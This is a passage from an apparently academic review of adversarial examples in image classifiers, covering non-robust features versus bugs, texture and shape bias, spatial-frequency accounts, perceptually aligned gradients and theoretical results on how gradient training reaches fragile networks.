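where $f$ is the network under attack, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ are the others, and $y$ is the true label. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled the chosen network on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD. Only 0.8% of its examples had the intended effect on a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

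Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on his examples gave 2.5% of clean test images their true label and 75.9% the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible content. With PGD examples, 23.7% got the true label and 40.4% the shifted label, so non-robust features had some influence but visible content had more. Ilyas and colleagues got the reverse result with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. How much a network relies on each kind of feature evidently depends on the details of the set-up.

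His examples are adversarial bugs, which exploit quirks of one trained network rather than predictive patterns in the data. He also constructed a dataset where adversarial examples can only be bugs. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds robustly even when every pixel may change by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. After a ResNet-18 was trained to fit 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could alter its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

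Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They had argued that fixing bugs would not be enough, since the predictive but fragile patterns would remain. They added that bugs fit their account of transfer, because the examples that carry no useful features are the ones that fail to transfer.

### Features that help only some kinds of training

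In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are useful beyond supervised training. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they filtered images through robust and ordinary networks to obtain robust and non-robust versions. They then trained networks on these versions with three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches differently altered copies of an image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised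 training but 0.074 with contrastive learning.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one training method. The low ratios are weak evidence for this. A filtered image still mostly shows the random picture it started from, and training without labels does little to make a network represent anything fainter. The linear classifier could therefore do badly even if the faint pattern predicted the label perfectly. Their transfer experiment does not have this problem. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture stayed the same. So if shared features explain transfer, networks share them mainly when they have the same training objective.

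Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained a network on adversarial images with permuted labels, so that it should learn only non-robust features, and tested it on robustified test images. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the network should score below chance, because any visible content it had learned would point to the wrong class. On nine groups of ImageNet classes it scored 22% to 24%, against 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 it scored 11% to 14%, against 10% for guessing, which is only weak evidence.

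Springer and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer best when the attacker makes them on a slightly robust network, one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of around 1/16. Ordinary networks are apparently more similar to such a network than to each other. This counts against a theory that attributes transfer to the most fragile features, though less so if robust and fragile features overlap.

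### Measuring the mix of bugs and features

Crawford and colleagues proposed a score to tell the two kinds of adversarial example apart. They average the outputs of four retrained copies of the attacked network, measure how far this average moves between the original image and the altered one, and divide that by the typical distance between natural images of the same two classes. A score near 1 means that the alteration moves the average output about as far as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 indicates a bug.

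Two tests support this reading. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training to adversarial images with a budget of 16/255. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples kept the target label, compared with only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which went back to their true label. When they repeated the shifted-label experiment, training on PGD examples gave 33.4% accuracy on clean images, and training on non-transferring ones gave 7.8%.

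The next table gives for four CIFAR-10 networks the percentage of successful PGD examples that scored below 0.10. A dash marks a budget with no reported figure.

| Network | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware training | 27.8 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Ordinary training on robustified images | – | 40.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | – | – |
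| Adversarial training | – | – | 42.8 | 36.6 | 24.5 | 3.5 |

Bugs are common when the attacker has a small budget and rare when the budget is large, but they still exist at 8/255, the budget Nakkiran used to make his. PGD keeps raising the target's score after the label has changed, and with a large enough budget it adds features that other networks also recognise. The percentages therefore describe what PGD finds, not everything an attacker could find. The score also can't separate features of the data from quirks shared by all networks of one architecture. Crawford and colleagues regard bugs and feature-based examples as ends of a spectrum.

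The measure helps to explain a weakness in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. When Crawford and colleagues reproduced it, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 61.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but a network trained on the robustified images had only 2.0%. (This budget allows changes with an ℓ2 norm up to seven times the budget of 0.25 at which Ilyas and colleagues reported 48%.) Over 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored above 0.10, which points to non-robust features rather than bugs. The new network had learned such features again, which is possible if, as Springer and colleagues suggested, robust features have fragile parts. Because the robustified set still contained non-robust features, the experiment can't show how robust a network would be if it learned only robust ones.

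The best evidence that bugs and features are separate weaknesses comes from a training method that affects only one of them. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It made bugs much rarer and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to manipulate features remained 0.38, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network, and robust accuracy at 5/255 remained 0.7%.

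Adversarial vulnerability therefore has at least two causes. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images shows that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no non-robust features, and the shifted-label experiment shows that non-robust features in real data generalise. These features probably matter more than bugs at the usual budget, because sharpness-aware training removes many bugs, yet the network still fails almost completely at 5/255. A network without non-robust features could still have bugs, but no one has yet built one, so how many it would have is unknown.

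### When a network ignores a real change

Networks also fail in the opposite way, by keeping their answer when the correct label has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its full output. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the output numbers serve as class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first.

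The network's error rate on ImageNet was about the same as an ordinary ResNet-18's, and a gradient-based search found the same failure in a ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed this failure to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which does not train a network to use all the evidence about a class when a few features predict the label well. This resembles Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of non-robust features, since in both cases training rewards whatever predicts the label, whether or not people would use it.

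Defences can make this failure worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to MNIST digits that alter which digit people see. Their automated method finds the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moves the original towards it, up to a set limit. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, this changed the label people gave to 37% of the digits, and changes made by hand did so for 88%.

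They tried these images on a network proven to give 87% of test digits their original label under every change of up to 0.4. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the original label was no longer right for these images. Among the networks they tested, the more robust ones disagreed with people more often.

A smaller budget avoids some of these errors, but the network may then react to larger changes that don't affect the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this conflict has no easy solution, because a distance measure that always ranked images of the same class as closer would already solve the classification task. They attribute the excessive invariance to overly robust features, which predict the labels in a dataset and remain predictive under every permitted change but omit some of the features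 people use to classify images. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks withstood large changes, and they expect the same conflict on photographs once networks become robust enough there.

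## Textures, frequencies and gradients that people can recognise

The experiments on non-robust features show that fragile patterns can predict labels, but they don't show what these patterns look like. Researchers have tried to describe them as textures, as fine detail at high spatial frequencies, and through the gradients of networks that resist attack. A description explains vulnerability only if a network that stops relying on the pattern it describes also becomes harder to fool.

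### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50's 22.1%. For three other networks, the figure ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

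A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning outlines. One limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images, against 92.9% for a ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images chose shape over texture 81% of the time and was more robust to noise and most other distortions.

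This would plausibly help against attacks too. Texture consists of fine, often faint detail that small pixel changes can overwrite, while moving an outline takes larger changes. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on ResNet-50s trained on photographs, stylized images or both. The table combines their results with Geirhos and colleagues' figures for networks trained in the same ways.

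| Training images | Shape choices | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, budget 3/32 | Accuracy under attack, budget 3/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22% | 76.1% | 52.1% | 34.7% |
| Stylized images | 81% | 60.2% | 39.6% | 25.5% |
| Both | – | 74.6% | 53.9% | 38.5% |

The network trained only on stylized images did worst under attack. It also had the lowest standard accuracy, and it kept about two thirds of that accuracy at the smaller budget, a similar share to the network trained on photographs. Relying on shape therefore gave it no protection. Training on both kinds of image helped slightly, though the attack was weak.

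Adversarial training makes networks favour shape over texture. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, trained three architectures with an ℓ2 budget of 3. On average, the robust networks chose shape 67% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary networks. The robust ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 0.35% for the ordinary one, although it chose shape less often than Geirhos and colleagues' stylized network.

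Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Among the adversarially trained models, robust accuracy was highest in those that chose shape and texture about equally often, and it fell as shape choices became more common. Among the other models, shape bias had no significant correlation with adversarial robustness. Similarly, for ordinary distortions, *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concluded that shape bias is mostly a by-product of stylized training and does not cause that training's benefits.

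### Whether networks prefer texture at all

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found three flaws in the original test. The texture images also carried colours and contours. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

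Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of pattern at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They shuffled the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt large-scale shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, and smoothed surfaces while keeping edges to reduce texture. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| Observer | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
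|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But the comparison between texture and shape is uneven, because by their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 might have lost far more accuracy if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removed shape. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Shuffling nine large tiles reduced this network's accuracy only slightly, so it evidently depends more on small local patterns than on the overall outline, whether one calls those patterns textures or local shapes.

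Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches and point out that the share of shape choices hides how well a network recognises either pattern. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A network's score could therefore rise just because it has become worse at textures. Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 became worse at textures but also better at shapes, as its accuracy fell from 58% to 34% on scrambled images and rose from 4% to 22% on silhouettes.

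CLIP's vulnerability to adversarial examples is the hardest to explain by a reliance on texture, because CLIP responds to the loss of shape and texture almost exactly as people do. A network can therefore rely on the same broad kinds of pattern as people and still use them in a fragile way.

### Spatial frequencies

Texture is hard to define, but spatial frequency has an exact definition. Any greyscale image $x$ of $N \times N$ pixels is a sum of waves,

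$$x(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k,l} c_{kl}\, e^{2\pi i (ka+lb)/N},$$

where $k$ and $l$ set how often a wave repeats across and down the image, and $c_{kl}$ gives its strength and position. This is the Fourier decomposition. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter only the high ones.

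The squared ℓ2 length of an image or a perturbation is the sum of its $|c_{kl}|^2$. In natural photographs, most of this sum comes from low frequencies, so a perturbation of fixed length can overwhelm the image's small high-frequency coefficients while barely changing the low-frequency ones. High frequencies are therefore low-variance directions, in which a feature can predict the label without being robust.

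Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks could correctly classify some high-pass images that look like noise to people, while failing on low-pass versions that people recognise easily. They proposed this use of high-frequency components as a partial explanation of adversarial examples.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues measured how sensitive image classifiers are to each frequency by adding one wave at a time, of fixed ℓ2 norm, to the images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with random noise made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies, but more vulnerable to corruptions concentrated at low frequencies, such as fog and reduced contrast.

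Gavrikov and Keuper found a similar pattern across their 48 networks. Networks that did relatively well on low-pass images tended to be more robust to attacks, and those with the highest robust accuracy could recognise almost nothing in high-pass images. But networks that did equally badly on high-pass images varied widely in robustness, so ignoring high frequencies seems to accompany robustness but not to be enough to produce it.

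Chen and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. Adversarial training made the filters much smoother in two networks. A measure of how much neighbouring weights differ fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. AlexNet's smoother first layer also blocked random pixel noise. But in the ResNet-50, the average of this measure rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, even though this network became the most robust of the three. Smoother filters are therefore one route to robustness, but adversarial training can work without making filters smoother throughout the network.

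In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) varied the frequencies in training images to imitate how human sight develops. Their networks were first trained on blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless images, which became clearer over 25 simulated years. To imitate low contrast sensitivity, the researchers deleted every wave whose strength fell below a threshold. This step alone raised the share of shape choices from 34% to 73%, whereas blur alone raised it to 41%. Deleting the weak waves also contributed most to robustness.

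With all the steps combined, accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%, but the perturbation budget was only 0.001. That is about a quarter of one step on the 255-step colour scale and less than a thirtieth of 8/255. The method also changed both shape preference and frequency use, so the experiment can't show which change made the networks harder to fool.

### Attacks outside the high frequencies

Maiya and colleagues (2021) found in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies of adversarial changes depend on the dataset and are not confined to either end of the spectrum, so adversarial examples are not simply high-frequency noise that a low-pass filter would remove. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks concentrate at lower frequencies than attacks on ordinary ones. An attacker uses whichever frequencies the network is most sensitive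 to, and training can shift these without removing the vulnerability.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared the frequencies at which noise disrupts recognition in people and networks. They added noise to low-contrast grey images in one frequency band at a time and measured how much of it reduced accuracy to 50%. The 14 people were sensitive to noise in a range about one octave wide, so the highest frequency was about twice the lowest. For the 76 networks, the range was 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide and extended both above and below the human one. Stronger adversarial training widened the range further, although one would expect it to narrow if robustness came from using frequencies as people do.

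This widening may come from the test. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise, so very little noise brings their accuracy down to 50%. When Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this by measuring accuracy relative to each network's accuracy on the low-contrast images, adversarially trained networks clustered at the narrow end. The wide range in ordinary networks is better established than the effect of adversarial training on it.

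Rahaman and colleagues showed in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019) that networks tend to learn low-frequency functions first. This is compatible with the high-frequency account because "frequency" here means how rapidly the network's output oscillates as its input changes, not how fine a pattern in the image is. For example, a linear classifier whose weights form a fine checkerboard responds to a high-frequency image pattern, yet its output changes at a constant rate. A preference for smooth functions therefore does not stop a network from learning fragile fine detail.

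### Why robust gradients resemble objects

In an ordinary network, the gradient of a class score with respect to the input looks like noise, and following it from a photograph of a dog towards "cat" produces a grainy picture of a dog. In an adversarially trained network, features of a cat start to appear in the picture. Researchers call gradients that produce such recognisable features perceptually aligned gradients.

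Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to generate images with a network trained only to classify. They sampled a rough starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the class, then raised the class score by gradient ascent. Similar procedures filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution images and turned one kind of object into another. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom and colleagues approximately reconstructed images from their representations in a robust network's second-to-last layer. With an ordinary network, matching the representation in that layer often produced an image that looked nothing like the original.

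Networks can have gradients that people recognise without being trained on adversarial examples. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton also found such gradients under randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. The effect has limits even in robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues found that samples built from noise resembled their class only where the class region had the fewest dimensions.

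The two-coordinate Gaussian example used earlier for non-robust features shows why robust training has this effect. The class means are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$, so a change that really turns one class into the other points along $(1, 0.1)$. A linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector. The most accurate classifier has weights $(1, 40)$, which point 83° away from the difference between the classes. The robust classifier has weights of about $(0.84, 0.85)$, which point 40° away. Robust training gives less weight to the coordinate that an attacker can reverse with a small perturbation, so the gradient points closer to the visible difference between the classes.

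*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gave a more general explanation in terms of the data manifold. The gradient at an image has a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. If the network is much less sensitive to perpendicular changes, the perpendicular part is small and the gradient lies close to the manifold. A step along the gradient then changes the image in ways that natural images vary, which people can recognise.

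They also showed that the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible, behaves in this way. Its gradient satisfies

$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The first term on the right points towards more typical images of class $c$, and the second subtracts the direction towards more typical images in general. If every class lies near the same manifold with the same small noise around it, the parts of the two terms perpendicular to the manifold cancel. Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment as similarity to the gradients of generative models, and found that it rose with robustness off the manifold, but that too much robustness reduced both alignment and accuracy.

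The result for the Bayes classifier depends on the perpendicular directions carrying no information about the class. In the Gaussian example, the low-variance coordinate is highly predictive, so the Bayes classifier relies on it, and the classifier's gradient is badly aligned as a result. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that real images contain many such features, maximum accuracy alone will not produce recognisable gradients.

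In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested whether training a network to have gradients that people can recognise makes it robust. They trained networks on unaltered images but added a penalty when the gradient pointed away from a target direction, which they took from sources such as images of the desired class or a generative model. The resulting networks were substantially more robust than ordinary ones, and the penalty also improved adversarial training.

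This experiment is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across existing networks, because it changed the gradients directly. The result is expected for a linear classifier, since the direction of the weights sets the angle of the decision boundary, and aligning them undoes boundary tilting. In a deep network, gradients that are well aligned at the training images may not stay aligned throughout the region an attacker can reach. The experiment also doesn't show that recognisable gradients themselves protect a network. The penalty may work by making the network less sensitive to directions in which a small change is enough to alter its output, and recognisable gradients may be a sign of that reduced sensitivity.

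### Adversarial changes that affect people

If people also rely on some of the patterns that attacks exploit, adversarial changes should influence them too. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using changes that fooled several networks at once. People saw the altered images for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two classes. Their answers shifted towards the attacker's target. The same changes had less effect when they were turned upside down before being added, so reduced image quality alone does not explain the shift.

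Adversarial changes can influence people's judgements even when they have time to look closely. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked questions such as which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 of the 255 steps. The effect was small and appeared in a forced comparison, so it does not mean that people mistook the object for a cat.

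Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained much larger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Image changes made with ordinary networks had little effect on how people classified the images, but changes of the same ℓ2 length made with adversarially trained networks often altered people's answers and could steer them towards a chosen class. These changes were larger than those that fool ordinary networks, but still in a range where researchers had assumed human vision to be stable.

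This makes human vision weaker evidence that a classifier can ignore every small change. It also fits Springer and colleagues' suggestion that many fragile features are small parts of patterns people recognise. But changes made to fool ordinary networks affect people only weakly, so most of what makes those networks so easy to fool has little influence on people.

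## How gradient training selects fragile solutions

Adversarial training finds parameter settings that are far more robust than the ones ordinary training reaches. A large network can fit its training set in many ways, and a training method tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Theorists call this tendency implicit bias and mostly study it to explain why networks do well on new data, but it can also make networks fragile.

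### Two networks that fit the same data

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, compare two networks on a very simple training set. It consists of $d$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$ with $d$ coordinates each. All have length $\sqrt d$ and are perpendicular to each other. Half have the label $y = +1$ and half $y = -1$. Both networks have one hidden neuron per training input and compute

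$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

The first network has weights $w_j = 2x_j/d$ and biases $b_j = -1$. The second has $w_j = x_j/d$ and no biases. Both give every training input exactly the right output, $+1$ or $-1$.

In the first network, each neuron receives $+1$ from its own training input and $-1$ from all the others, so only one neuron is active at each training input. An attacker has to move the input by $\sqrt d/2$ to switch that neuron off or another one on. For an input with 3,072 coordinates, this distance is 27.7, half the length of the input.

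In the second network, the other neurons receive exactly 0, so any positive input switches them on. Suppose we add $4/d$ times the sum of all inputs labelled $-1$ to an input labelled $+1$. Each of the $d/2$ neurons for the $-1$ inputs then outputs $4/d$, which lowers the network's output by 2, from $+1$ to $-1$. The change has length $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.8$, however large $d$ is.

The fragile network has smaller parameters, with squares that add up to $d+1$, compared with $2d+4$ for the robust one. In a network with just two neurons, one for each class, the squares add up to only 3 if each neuron's weights are the sum of its class's inputs divided by $d$. A change of length 1 then moves any training input to this network's decision boundary.

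### Margins in parameter space and in input space

Small parameters matter because of a theorem by Lyu and Li, which Ji and Telgarsky later extended. It concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. Two-layer ReLU networks are homogeneous with $L = 2$. Rescaling the parameters $\theta$ changes no prediction, so only their direction matters. The theorem describes this direction under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for the exponential or logistic loss. Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, the direction converges to one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions (the KKT conditions) of

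$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Training therefore leads towards networks that achieve a given output margin on the training examples with the smallest parameter norm, or equivalently, the largest margin for a given norm. This happens because, once every example is classified correctly, enlarging the parameters keeps lowering the loss, and the remaining loss comes mostly from the examples with the smallest margins. Training may not reach the true optimum, since other points can also satisfy the first-order conditions.

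For a linear classifier with weights of length 1 and no bias, the size of the output equals the input's distance from the decision boundary, so maximising the margin also maximises robustness. In a two-layer network, the distance also depends on how fast the output changes as the input moves, and small parameters do not keep that rate low. The negative biases in the example make the robust network harder to attack by keeping most of its neurons switched off, but they also increase the norm of its parameters, so margin maximisation discourages them.

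### From single inputs to clusters

Vardi and colleagues proved that when training inputs are nearly perpendicular, every network that satisfies the max-margin conditions is fragile. With $m$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$ and a fixed share in each class, a change of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ in length flips the output. But a network that withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$ exists for the same data.

The attacker subtracts a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from inputs labelled $+1$ and adds it to the others. This perturbation depends only on the training set, so it works on every training input and on every network to which training might converge, whatever the network's width or starting weights. The theorem therefore reproduces both universal perturbations and transfer between networks.

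It allows only about $d/3$ training inputs if they are exactly perpendicular, and about $\sqrt d$ if they point in random directions. Experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs, or about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions, gave the same result. A single change much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the predicted labels of all the inputs on the margin, which were at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. But the labels were random, so these experiments concern only memorised examples.

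*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to new inputs. The data form $k$ clusters, each with a single label. The cluster means have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, and each coordinate has normal noise with a standard deviation of at most 1. A network can classify these data accurately and withstand changes of up to $\sqrt d/8$ if it has one neuron per cluster, with weights $4\mu_j/d$ for the cluster mean $\mu_j$ and a bias of $-2$. Training instead leads to networks that are accurate on new inputs, but a single change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ fools them on nearly all of those inputs. This happens with only about $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, enough to include every cluster.

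Near any given input, the trained network responds to all $k$ cluster directions at once, while the robust network responds to only one. An attacker can therefore move the input a little along each of the $k$ directions, and the effects on the trained network add up. If the clusters are tight, this data can be classified robustly, since a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate and withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$. The trained network's fragility also doesn't come from large gradients perpendicular to the data, because the max-margin conditions make each neuron's weights a combination of training inputs.

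The theorem requires very high dimensions or very tight clusters. With exactly perpendicular means and $\sigma = 1$, its assumptions require $d$ to exceed about 1.4 million for even two clusters. With $\sigma = 1/\sqrt d$, they allow nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions, but $\sqrt{d/k}$ is then smaller than $\sqrt d$ by only a factor of three.

The harmful change also differs from the noise-like changes that fool deep networks on photographs. If both classes have the same number of clusters, the harmful change is a multiple of the difference between the class averages, as in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers of digits.

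### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied which features a network learns when several of them predict the label perfectly. It measured a feature's complexity by the minimum number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies perfectly using that feature alone. In the main synthetic dataset, the first of 50 coordinates is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. On each of the other 49 coordinates, the two classes alternate in five slabs, so the boundary needs four pieces.

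To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they replaced the feature's values in the test data with random ones unrelated to the label. They then scored how well the network's output still separated the classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the simple first coordinate lowered the score to 0.5, but randomising all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.0. The same happened with 249 slab coordinates. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple coordinate was missing.

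The same happened with images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. When the simple coordinate could predict only 95% of labels, while each slab coordinate could predict all of them, test accuracy was 94% to 95%.

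Relying on a single feature makes a classifier less robust. A classifier that combined all $d$ coordinates would withstand ℓ2 changes of order $\sqrt d$, but one that uses a single coordinate can be fooled by a change whose size does not grow with $d$. In the combined images, the digit accounted for 99.3% of the squared length of a universal perturbation for one network. Adversarial training made the networks somewhat more robust by combining several simple features, but they still ignored the complex ones.

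Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and noise. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier work had no general definition of a feature, and gave a rigorous one for one-hidden-layer networks.

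Simple features are not always fragile. For example, a white digit on a black background probably withstands larger changes than a photograph of a car. The experiments show that networks can ignore features that would have protected them, but the researchers built the datasets to contain such features, and nobody knows how many photographs have them.

In both these results and those on clusters, training ends at a nearly linear function, while the robust function has more bends. The two sets of results seem to conflict because the fragile network responds to too few directions here but too many on clusters.

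### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, showed how the bias could favour robustness instead. They used nearly the same clustered data, scaled so that the $K$ cluster centres have length 1, and replaced the ReLU neuron with

$$v\,\frac{[\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)]^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. A larger $p$ weakens the response to inputs that point in a different direction from the weights.

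Suppose the data has $K$ clusters. A ReLU classifier with one neuron for each class's average direction and a classifier with $p \ge 2$ and one neuron for each cluster are both accurate. However, a perturbation of size about $1/\sqrt K$ can fool the first, while the second withstands perturbations up to about $\sqrt2/2$, half the distance between two cluster centres. For ten clusters, these sizes are 0.32 and 0.71.

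When the starting weights are very small, the choice of $p$ affects how neurons turn early in training. Each training input that activates a neuron pulls on that neuron's direction with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. With $p = 1$, all these inputs pull equally, and the neuron turns towards the class average. With $p = 3$, an input with a cosine of 0.6 pulls four times as hard as one with a cosine of 0.3, so the neuron tends to turn towards the nearest centre.

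Parameter size supports the same conclusion. To output 1 on each of a class's $K_1$ centres, separate neurons need squared parameters that sum to at least $2K_1$, whatever $p$ is, while a single averaging neuron needs $2K_1^{p/2}$. For six clusters, the averaging neuron's sum is 4.9 with $p = 1$ and 29.4 with $p = 3$, compared with at least 12 for separate neurons. With $p = 3$ the network is still homogeneous, but the more robust solution now has the smaller parameters.

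In 2024, Min and Vidal proved only part of the early phase and conjectured the rest. Their simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions supported the conjecture. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that gradient flow with this kind of activation finds a classifier with the best possible robustness on such data, without training on adversarial examples. They also cite a later proof that ordinary ReLU training from small weights reaches the averaging classifier.

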